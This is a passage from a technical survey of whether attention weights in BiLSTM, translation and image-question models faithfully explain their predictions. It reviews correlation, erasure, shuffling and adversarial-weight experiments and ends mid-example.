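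The attention model picked more "highly informative" phrases than any other method in this comparison, but a much simpler method did about as well. The simpler method picked the phrase whose wording was most similar to the official description of the code, without looking inside any prediction model. A phrase about a blocked artery is informative about the code for a blocked artery whether or not the model used that phrase. The ratings therefore show that attention found phrases a doctor would accept, but not that those phrases produced the predictions.

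### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton warned that researchers who design explanations to satisfy people could end up with plausible but misleading ones. Jacovi and Goldberg made the distinction explicit in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and argued that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because the raters don't know how the model reached its output.

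A heatmap can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews based on the director's name. A heatmap that highlights "dreadful" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the director's name is faithful but will seem wrong to most readers. The second heatmap is more useful because it reveals a fault in the classifier. Drawing on Jacovi and Goldberg, Luo and colleagues describe convincing explanations of inaccurate or biased predictions as a possible worst case, for example when a court uses a model to predict whether someone will reoffend.

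Faithfulness alone is not enough either. Bibal and colleagues point out that the most faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself, which no one can understand. An explanation has to leave things out, so we need to check whether it leaves out anything that mattered.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured both qualities in the same model. Their task was to predict how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, "I" feels positively about "my collaborator". Human annotators had also marked the words that express the feeling, here "respect".

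Zhong and colleagues trained an ordinary attention model built on a BiLSTM, then a second version with an extra loss term that pulled its attention weights towards the marked words. On the MPQA collection, the extra term raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%.

Crowd workers judged the plausibility of heatmaps from the two models for sentences that both had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, they found the ordinary heatmap sensible 87.9% of the time and the trained one 93.3% of the time. They preferred the trained heatmap in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 18.0%, with no preference in the rest.

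To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. They treated the word that caused the largest fall as the most influential, then went through the words from largest attention weight to smallest until they reached it. For the trained model on MPQA, this took 17 words on average, and the words ranked above the influential one held 0.688 of the total weight. Zhong and colleagues put the chance level at 0.5, so by this measure the weights were a worse guide than a random order.

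However, the figure of 0.5 is right only when the weights are nearly equal. If one word in a 20-word sentence has a weight of 0.9 and the others share the rest, a random order gives an average of about 0.90. Training had pushed these weights towards a few words, so 0.688 may not be worse than chance. The count of 17 words is easier to interpret. A random order gives that average in sentences of 33 words, so unless the sentences were much longer than this, the weights were little or no help in finding the influential word. In either case, people almost always found the heatmaps sensible but could learn very little from them about which word mattered most.

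Zhong and colleagues suspected the human annotations were the cause, because the marked phrases in MPQA are long and include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the marked phrases average a little over four words, and extra words inside them would usually push the influential word down only a few places, not to seventeenth. The influential word was probably often outside the marked phrase.

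The gap didn't appear in the other collection, whose sentences describe one party helping or harming another and whose marked phrases average fewer than two words. There, the ordinary model needed 8.46 words on average to reach the influential one when its prediction was correct, and the trained model needed 2.02. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the ordinary model gave more weight to "Medicare", while the trained model gave more weight to "hurt". Training attention on human annotations can therefore make the weights more faithful as well as more plausible, but it doesn't guarantee both.

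### Attention and word alignments

Translation allows a more systematic comparison with human judgement, because linguists can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used 508 German–English sentence pairs marked this way, with 10,534 links in total. They trained two LSTM translators, one with input-feeding and one without. Input-feeding, which Luong and colleagues had tried, links each attention step to the next.

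For each English word, they took the German word with the largest attention weight as the model's alignment and computed the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement with the human links. They also tested GIZA++, a conventional program built to align words.

| System | Alignment error rate | BLEU on the same sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Attention without input-feeding | 0.60 | 23.85 |
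| Attention with input-feeding | 0.37 | 27.18 |
| GIZA++ | 0.31 | – |

The better translator also had weights closer to the human alignments, and it aligned words nearly as well as a program designed for that task. This supports the early claim that attention learns alignments. But another model of the same general kind had an alignment error rate of 0.60, so its largest weight was often on the wrong word even though it could still translate.

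Ghader and Monz then sorted the input-feeding model's results by part of speech, comparing all the weights, not just the largest, with the human alignment. The two agreed most closely for nouns. For verbs, the mismatch was almost twice as large and the weights were more spread out, although humans linked verbs to only slightly more source words than nouns, an average of 1.2 compared with 1.1. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns.

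They concluded that the model needs information from other parts of the sentence to translate a verb. This is plausible, since an English verb's form can depend on its subject and the German sentence may place the parts of the verb far apart. But their evidence is a correlation. Among verbs, weights that matched the human alignment more closely went with only slightly better predictions. That would also be true if the spread-out weights did no harm, or if the English words already written made most verbs easy to guess. To separate these possibilities, they would have needed to change the weights and see whether the predictions got worse.

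A mismatch with human alignments is weak evidence that attention weights are unfaithful, because a linguist marks which words mean the same thing, while predicting the next word can depend on other words too. For the same reason, a close match doesn't prove that the weights are faithful.

### Attention and where people look

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison for images in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. Their models answered questions about photographs, such as "What type is the surface?". To find out which regions people would use, the researchers showed crowd workers a blurred photograph, a question and its answer. The workers sharpened parts of the photograph by rubbing them with the mouse. They had to sharpen as little as possible while still allowing someone else to answer the question.

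The maps were good enough for this purpose. A second group of people, who saw only the partly sharpened images, answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs. Das and colleagues collected maps for almost 60,000 questions and used 1,374 of them for the comparison.

They scaled every map to a 14 by 14 grid and compared the rank order of the cells instead of their weights. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant makes softmax weights more or less concentrated but doesn't change their order. For example, doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A rank correlation of 1 means the cells are in the same order in both maps, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

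The table compares the human maps with maps from two attention models, one of which produces separate maps for the question's words, phrases and full text. Saliency here means a prediction of where people look when they view a photograph without being asked a question about it.

| Map | All human maps | Human maps away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
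| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, full question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency, no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

The attention maps were only weakly related to the human ones. Saliency, which did not use the question, did much better. Much of its advantage arose because people tend to photograph, and ask about, things in the middle of the picture. A fixed map that favours the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, well above that of any of the attention models.

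Das and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only human maps that did not favour the centre. The correlation with human maps then fell below zero for the saliency maps but stayed slightly above zero for the attention maps. This suggests that the model's attention did respond to the question, though its response was only a little like people's. The test is harsh because it removes the questions for which a map focused on the centre of the picture would have been right.

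Xu and colleagues had relied on selected examples when they wrote that their model's alignments matched human intuition very strongly. The match was poor when measured numerically on more than a thousand questions, although the task and the models were different.

Even so, Das and colleagues measured only plausibility. Their models answered about 60% of questions correctly, but could have used regions that people would not choose, because different regions can be enough to answer the same question. For example, any region that contains the cat is enough to tell which animal is in the picture. Das and colleagues also note that people could probably still answer with some pixels blacked out at random, so no single map contains exactly the regions an answer requires.

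### Three premises behind the explanation

Suppose a BiLSTM classifier labels the review "a dull film with a great cast" as negative, and its heatmap shows a weight of 0.6 on "dull". A reader will probably conclude that the word "dull" caused the negative label. This conclusion depends on three premises.

1. **A larger weight means a larger influence.** The weight of 0.6 has to mean that the state at "dull" affected the output more than the states with smaller weights. This can fail when the vectors differ greatly in length. In some of Graves's networks, for example, a step with a small weight dominated the average because its vector was so long. The later layers may also respond more to some directions than to others.

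2. **Different weights would have changed the answer.** If the model would have called the review negative with most of its weight on "film" or "cast", then the weight on "dull" doesn't explain the label. This can happen when several hidden states lead to the same answer, because averaging them in other proportions then makes little difference. Jain and Wallace published the best-known tests of this premise and the first one in 2019.

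3. **A weight on a position is a weight on the word there.** The model put its weight on the hidden state at the position of "dull", and that state also contains information from the words around it. In the same way, the state at "film" may contain much of the information from "dull". Some translation models even put their largest weights consistently one word away from the correct source word and still translate well.

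## Whether a larger weight means a larger influence

To check whether larger attention weights go with larger influence, researchers need a measure of influence that doesn't use the weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) estimated how much each input word affected the output and compared these estimates with the attention weights. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) removed attention weights from trained models and recorded how the predictions changed.

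### Gradient and leave-one-out importance

A word's gradient importance is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. Jain and Wallace represented each word as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 for all the others. The model uses this list to look up the word's vector. If $x_t$ is the entry that equals 1 at position $t$, the gradient importance of that word is

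$$g_t = \left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's output, such as the probability that a review is positive. Lowering the entry from 1 to 0.99 shrinks the word's vector by 1%. If that changes the probability by 0.003, the word's gradient importance is about 0.3.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while they computed these gradients, so the result describes what happens when a word changes but every position keeps the weight that a heatmap would show.

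Leave-one-out importance measures a larger change. The program deletes the word at position $t$, runs the whole model again, including attention, and compares the two outputs:

$$\Delta_t = \text{TVD}(\hat y(x_{-t}),\ \hat y(x))$$

Here $x_{-t}$ is the text without the word, and TVD is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

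This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set into the other. If deleting "dull" changes a review's probabilities from 90% negative and 10% positive to 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2. It is 0 when nothing changes and never exceeds 1.

Attention weights and importance scores are on different scales, so Jain and Wallace compared only how they rank the words. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words in a text:

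$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the two measures put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $n$ is the number of words. For example, suppose the attention weights are 0.50 on "dull", 0.25 on "great", 0.15 on "cast" and 0.10 on "film", and the gradient importances are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The two measures disagree on the order of "film" and "great" and on the order of "film" and "cast". They agree on the other four pairs, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

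Like the rank correlation that Das and colleagues used for image maps, τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

### Correlations on twelve tasks

Jain and Wallace's main models encode a text with a BiLSTM, apply additive attention to the hidden states, and pass the context vector to a final layer that makes the prediction. Models with dot-product attention gave broadly similar results.

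Seven of the tasks were to assign one of two labels to film reviews, tweets about bad reactions to drugs, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, news articles about business or world affairs, and hospital discharge summaries. Four were question-answering tasks, one using CNN news articles and three from bAbI, the collection that Graves and colleagues used to test the DNC. The last task, SNLI, was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

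The table gives the mean τ between attention weights and each importance measure. A range means that the average differed between labels.

| Task | Average words | τ with gradients | τ with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 |
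| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 |

On IMDB, attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On 20 Newsgroups, the lower of the two averages corresponds to 54%. The correlation was statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review and every discharge summary, mainly because long texts contain so many word pairs that even a weak correlation is significant.

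Gradient and leave-one-out importance agreed much better with each other than either did with attention. Their τ was on average about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients, and more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out. SNLI was the one exception. The agreement is notable because the gradient measure holds the attention weights fixed, while leave-one-out recomputes them.

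*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) also reports only modest correlations between attention and gradients in BiLSTM models on two collections of hospital notes. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation tests convincing but disputed the conclusions Jain and Wallace drew from a different experiment, which altered the attention weights.

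The result for 20 Newsgroups is weaker evidence than it looks. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced that classifier to use equal weights throughout training, its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. The learned weights therefore helped the classifier only slightly, and their order may not have mattered much. But AG News also barely needed attention, and its τ was around 0.4, similar to that of IMDB, which gained more from attention.

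### Do irrelevant words lower the correlation?

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, but someone looking at a heatmap mostly notices the few darkest words. Suppose only five words in a 179-word review matter to the model, and attention and gradients both rank those five first, in the same order, but rank the other 174 independently. The two rankings would agree on the words a reader notices, yet τ would average only 0.06. Only 880 of the 15,931 pairs would include at least one of the five words, and the rest would agree half the time on average.

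Jain and Wallace accepted that noise from irrelevant words could lower τ, but gave two reasons to think it isn't the whole explanation. First, the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, but these two measures correlated better with each other than with attention. Second, attention agreed much better with both measures when the model used a simple encoder that doesn't mix information between words, even though the texts contained just as many irrelevant words.

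Neither reason settles whether attention picks out the same top words as gradient and leave-one-out importance. Those two both measure the effect of changing an input word, so they may agree even about words whose effects are tiny. That would raise the τ between them without showing that either disagrees with attention about the important words. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top few words.

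The diabetes results show how little τ depends on the few most important words. Jain and Wallace thought that a few telltale words in a discharge summary indicate diabetes, so the measures should agree easily. However, the mean τ with gradients was 0.38 for summaries with a diabetes diagnosis and 0.47 for those without. In a text of 1,858 words, moving the most important word from the top of one ranking to the bottom changes τ by only about 0.002. The correlations are good evidence that attention doesn't rank all the words by influence, but testing whether large weights mark influential items requires examining those weights directly.

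### Erasing one weight

Serrano and Smith tested this by changing the weights themselves. They asked only whether attention weights rank hidden states by their effect on the output. This standard is easier for attention to meet because it ignores everything before the attention layer, including how words affect the hidden states.

They trained 24 text classifiers. Half used the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, with attention over words and then over sentences, and half had a single attention layer over all the words. Each had a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder. Some classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and the others predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

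Their test, erasure, takes four steps:

1. Run the model and record its label probabilities, $p$.
2. Set the chosen attention weight to zero and divide the others by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
3. Compute the new context vector and run the final layer on it to get new probabilities, $q$.
4. Compare $p$ with $q$.

For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, erasing the first and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero, and the final layer might respond to the shrinkage instead of the missing state.

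Some algebra shows how a weight affects the result. If $c$ is the original context vector and $c'$ the new one, erasing the weight of state $h_i$ gives

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(c - h_i)$$

The first factor grows quickly with the weight, from 0.11 at a weight of 0.1 to 1.5 at a weight of 0.6. The second is the difference between the average and the erased state. Erasing a state with a large weight therefore tends to have a large effect, but it changes nothing if the state is the same as the average or differs from it only in ways that don't affect the final layer's output.

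Serrano and Smith compared the outputs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

This measures how far each set of probabilities is from the average of the two sets. It is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no label has a nonzero probability in both. For the earlier change from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, it is 0.032. Jain and Wallace used the same measure to compare sets of attention weights.

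For each text, Serrano and Smith erased the largest weight and, separately, another weight chosen at random. In the vast majority of cases, erasing the largest weight changed the output more. The exceptions were mostly texts where the two weights were almost equal. This supports the premise that a larger weight means a larger influence, but even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost the same effect.

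Serrano and Smith also counted how often each erasure changed the predicted label. The table gives their results for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, whose last attention layer assigns weights to sentences.

| Dataset | Only the largest weight changes the label | Only the random weight does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
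| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

Erasing the largest weight changed the label 1.9 to 5.1 times as often as erasing a random one. The ratio was lowest for the Amazon reviews, probably because they average only 4.3 sentences, so the random choice was often the second-largest weight.

Removing the largest attention weight left the model's label unchanged in at least 85% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the models typically weight ten sentences or fewer. One likely reason is that several sentences can contain the same evidence. A question about sports, for example, may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic. A sentence with a large weight can therefore be the most influential one even if the model would have chosen the same label without it.

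### Erasing weights until the label changes

To test groups of weights, Serrano and Smith ranked the states, then erased them one at a time from the top until the predicted label changed. With a good ranking, the label should change after a few erasures. The ideal comparison would be the smallest group of states whose removal changes the label, but finding it can require trying every possible group, and 20 sentences can form more than a million groups.

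They instead compared four rankings:

- a random order
- the attention weights, from largest to smallest
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight
- the attention weight multiplied by that gradient

The gradient ranking orders states by how much a slight increase in each state's weight would strengthen the current decision, regardless of how much weight the state already has.

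Ranking by attention often changed the label sooner than a random order, but ranking by gradient usually did better. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient usually did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients.

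Attention does better when only one weight is removed. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the state with the largest attention weight changed more labels than erasing the state with the largest gradient. The algebra above suggests that the state with the largest gradient may strongly support the decision but have almost no weight, so erasing it has little effect. Multiplying the gradient by the weight accounts for both which way a state moves the decision and how much of the state goes into the average. In all 24 models, erasing the state with the largest product changed more labels than erasing the state with the largest weight.

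The rankings differed on heavily weighted words as well as those with tiny weights. In most models, removing states in gradient order had typically eliminated about 0.25 less of the total attention weight by the time the label changed, so the gradient ranking must have placed some heavily weighted states lower.

Serrano and Smith were also struck by how many states they had to remove to change the model's label, whichever ranking they used. In models with a single attention layer over hundreds of words, the label often stayed the same until they had erased a large share of the words. In such cases, even a perfect ranking would produce an explanation too long to use.

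### A weight has no sign

A large weight can be on evidence against the model's decision. Take a review of three sentences with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The final layer scores their hidden states at −1, 1 and 3, and labels the review positive if the weighted total is above 0. The total is

$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 0.4$$

so the label is positive. Erasing the largest weight raises the total to 1.8, because that sentence was arguing for the other label. Erasing the next-largest as well raises it to 3. Erasing only the sentence with a weight of 0.2, however, lowers the total to −0.25 and changes the label.

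In the tests of groups of weights, gradients have a sign, so the gradient ranking begins with states that support the decision, whereas the attention ranking may begin with states that oppose it. Part of the gradient ranking's advantage therefore comes from using the direction of influence as well as its size. Serrano and Smith recognised that another definition of importance might count a state that pushes towards any label. Attention's lack of a sign can't explain Jain and Wallace's low correlations, because both of their importance measures ignore direction too.

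Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the missing sign misleads. They took the item with the largest score in an explanation, removed it, and calculated the fall in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

Here $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the confidence in the predicted label $\hat y$, and $x^*$ is the removed item. Attention weights are always positive, so Liu and colleagues took the largest one to mean that its item supported the prediction. If removing that item raised the confidence, they counted a violation. They removed items by deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, or replacing them with a mask, and averaged the results of the three methods.

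The table shows the share of violations on Yelp reviews, AG News articles and VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The two middle rows each correct a different fault of the weights. Multiplying by the sign leaves the same item on top but can mark it as opposing the prediction. Multiplying by the size can change which item is on top, but that item is still treated as support. Each change prevents many of the violations, so the largest weight often falls on an item that opposed the prediction, and often on one that mattered less than another.

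The test counts any rise in confidence, however small, so some violations may involve items that hardly mattered. Even so, a reader who takes the word with the largest weight as a reason for the label would be wrong in more than a quarter of cases on each of these datasets. One Yelp review that the model labelled negative contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage". An attention heatmap could only shade both phrases in the same colour, so it could not show whether each one counted for or against the label.

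### A weight ignores the size of its vector

Attention multiplies each weight by a vector, so the vector's length also matters. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the two together:

$$\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the vector that attention multiplies by the weight $\alpha_j$, and the double bars denote length. Kobayashi and colleagues developed this measure for Transformers, but it applies to any weighted average. In the BiLSTM classifiers, the hidden state itself replaces $f(x_j)$.

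Differences in vector length probably make weight a less reliable guide to influence in Graves's networks with adaptive computation time, where a last step with a small weight could dominate the average, than in those classifiers. Each number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, which limits the vector's length. But a state whose entries are all near 0.9 is still about nine times as long as one whose entries are all near 0.1.

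Length isn't a complete correction either. If two states, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have equal weights, both are long, but erasing either one changes only the second entry of the average because their first entries are the same. A state's influence depends on how it differs from the average and whether the final layer responds to that difference. Length also has no sign, and Liu and colleagues found that multiplying the weights by vector length gave one of the highest violation rates among the methods they tested.

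### Imperfect standards for comparison

The disagreement may instead come from flaws in the other measures. Jain and Wallace argued that attention agreed poorly with several reasonable measures. They did not treat gradient or leave-one-out importance as ground truth, and they admitted that how strong a correlation an explanation needs is a matter of judgement.

Each of those measures can miss an important word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that gradients describe only tiny changes. People usually want to know what would happen without the word. If the model's response has levelled off, slightly weakening a decisive word may hardly affect the output. Leave-one-out importance misses words that repeat the same evidence. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either may change nothing because the other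 remains.

This objection applies less to Serrano and Smith's comparison of rankings. They used gradients only to find small groups of states, without assuming that gradients reveal the true order of importance. When erasing three states changes the label, but erasing states by attention weight, largest first, takes ten, the smaller group exists regardless of how they found it.

But a model trained on ordinary text has rarely seen sentences with words missing or replaced by zeros. Madsen and colleagues argue that its response to them therefore partly reflects how it handles unfamiliar input. The change in output after removing a word may then be weak evidence of that word's role in the original sentence.

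The problem affects the tests of attention to different degrees. Deleting one word from a long review usually leaves a fairly normal text, and erasing one attention weight and rescaling the others still produces an average of the same states. But when a program has erased nine-tenths of the words, the average contains only the remaining states, perhaps with weights the model would never have given them. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, the label changes that occur only after many erasures are therefore weaker evidence than the tests of single weights. Comparing rankings is somewhat safer, because each ranking involves the same kind of removal.

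Madsen and colleagues at the AI company Guide Labs propose training models for the test. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so replacing a word with a mask at test time gives it a kind of input it saw in training. This removes one source of doubt about the measured effect, but it doesn't help with a BiLSTM already trained without masks.

### Criteria that disagree

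Even valid measurements can rank two explanations in opposite orders, because they check different claims. Consider two criteria that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. If $s(x)$ is the model's confidence in its prediction and $R$ is the set of words that an explanation selects, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

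The comprehensiveness score is high when removing the words greatly weakens the prediction, and the sufficiency score is low when the words alone are nearly enough to produce it.

A classifier might call the review "awful, dreadful and never funny" negative with 95% confidence. "Awful" alone might give 90%, and the review without it 93%, since "dreadful" remains. "Never" alone might give 55%, but removing it could lower the confidence to 70%, because "funny" is no longer negated. "Awful" therefore has the better sufficiency score (0.05 against 0.40, where lower is better), while "never" has the better comprehensiveness score (0.25 against 0.02, where higher is better).

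Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these two criteria can contradict each other, and that each can contradict a third, called infidelity. An explanation does well on infidelity if its scores predict how much the output will change when the input changes. They argue that no single criterion is the correct one. A highlighted word could mean that the prediction depended on the word or that the word would have been enough, and the right test depends on which is meant.

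People who present attention heatmaps rarely say what the weights are meant to show, and how well the weights do depends on which claim is tested. In two of the image-question models that Liu and colleagues tested, attention weights had violation rates of about 40%, but they did at least as well as the product of weight and gradient on sufficiency. Infidelity would be a harsh test for attention weights, because a weight of 0.6 isn't meant to predict a change of 0.6 in any quantity.

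To say that a larger weight means a larger influence is mainly to say that changing a heavily weighted state should affect the output more than changing a lightly weighted one. The evidence partly supports this. The state with the largest weight usually has more influence than a random one, but the weights are unreliable for ranking all the inputs or finding a small group that the decision depends on.

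### Measuring the inputs directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that model developers who want to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction should use input-attribution methods, which they call saliency methods. Gradient and leave-one-out importance are simple examples. These methods assess how an input affects the output, while an attention weight is a factor in one multiplication between the two.

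Using attention weights instead of gradients saves little computation, because a program can calculate the gradients for all the words in a single backward pass, the same procedure used in training.

Input-attribution methods can also fail. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, integrated gradients, which averages gradients over many steps from a blank input to the real one. Its violation rate was 4% on one model that answers questions about images but 23% on a convolutional text classifier with additive attention. The product of attention weight and gradient had the lowest violation rate for almost all the models they tested, so attention weights can still be useful as part of a measure of influence. A developer can then remove the highest-scoring words and check whether the prediction changes.

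## Whether different weights would have changed the answer

The second premise behind reading a heatmap as an explanation is that the output would have been different if the same hidden states had received different weights. This premise concerns the weights as a whole, while erasing a weight tests one hidden state at a time.

Jain and Wallace tested this premise on the BiLSTM models they had used for their correlations. They ran the encoder once, kept its hidden states fixed, replaced the attention weights, and ran the final layer again. In one test they shuffled the original weights, and in another they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged.

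### Shuffling the weights

For each text, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the model's attention weights among the positions 100 times. After each shuffle, they measured the change in the model's output by total variation distance, which with two labels is the change in the probability of either label. They then took the median of the 100 changes.

Shuffling the weights is a drastic change for a long text. If one word of a 179-word review has a weight of 0.5, that weight stays on the same word in only about one shuffle in 179. If a model's answer depended on which words had the most weight, most shuffles should therefore change the answer substantially.

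Shuffling the attention weights barely changed the model's output for many texts, including some in every collection that had one very large weight. One film review contained the words "what a waste of time". The model put most of its weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) later repeated the test on LSTM models for sentiment, inference, question answering and paraphrase detection, and Bibal and colleagues report that the outputs again changed little.

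The main exception was the Diabetes task, where shuffling caused large changes for discharge summaries with the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace again attributed this to a few telltale words. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that, in the same results, shuffling also had a considerable effect on the questions about CNN articles, where the model has many possible answers.

### Searching for adversarial weights

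Random shuffles might miss weights that are very different and still give the same output, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. They looked for $k$ new sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that were as far as possible from the model's own weights $\hat\alpha$ and from one another:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

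Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose maximum is 0.69. Each new set of weights had to keep the output within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original. The tolerance was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes spread over many answers add up. The program ran gradient descent with a heavy penalty for exceeding the tolerance, then kept the most distant set that stayed within it.

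For the review above, the search moved attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. A heatmap of the new weights would suggest that the model classified the review as negative because of the word "was".

For many texts in the other collections, the search also found weights that diverged strongly from the originals, often by close to the maximum amount. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original weights included a large one. The Diabetes task was again the exception, because the search found only small divergences for summaries with the diagnosis, though it found large ones for summaries without it.

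Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody can say a model made a prediction because it attended to the input in a particular way, but they listed several reservations. The model's own scoring network might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Several explanations of one prediction might also be correct at once. They thought the model should then highlight all of them, but accepted that one sufficient explanation might satisfy others. They had tried only a few kinds of attention, mostly on recurrent encoders, and had not tested translation.

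### Why so many weights give the same output

The existence of alternative weights follows mostly from arithmetic. A binary classifier reduces the weighted average to a single number before it produces a probability. If $\theta$ holds the final layer's weights, that number is

$$z = \theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $s_t$ is the score that state $t$ would produce by itself. The $T$ attention weights have to sum to 1, which leaves $T-1$ directions in which they can vary. Keeping $z$ the same adds one more equation and, unless all the states have the same score, removes one more direction. The weights that give exactly the same output therefore form a set of dimension $T-2$. The requirement that weights can't be negative doesn't reduce this, because a softmax makes every weight positive and so leaves room to move each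 one slightly up or down.

For a 179-word review, the set has 177 dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point without calculating the dimension, noting that many ways of combining 179 numbers into one will unsurprisingly give the same result. A softmax over $K$ labels depends on $K-1$ differences between scores, so the dimension is generally $T-K$. More labels restrict the weights further, but many dimensions remain when the text has many more words than there are labels.

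The smallest example has three words. Suppose the states have scores of 4, 4 and 1, and the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The total is

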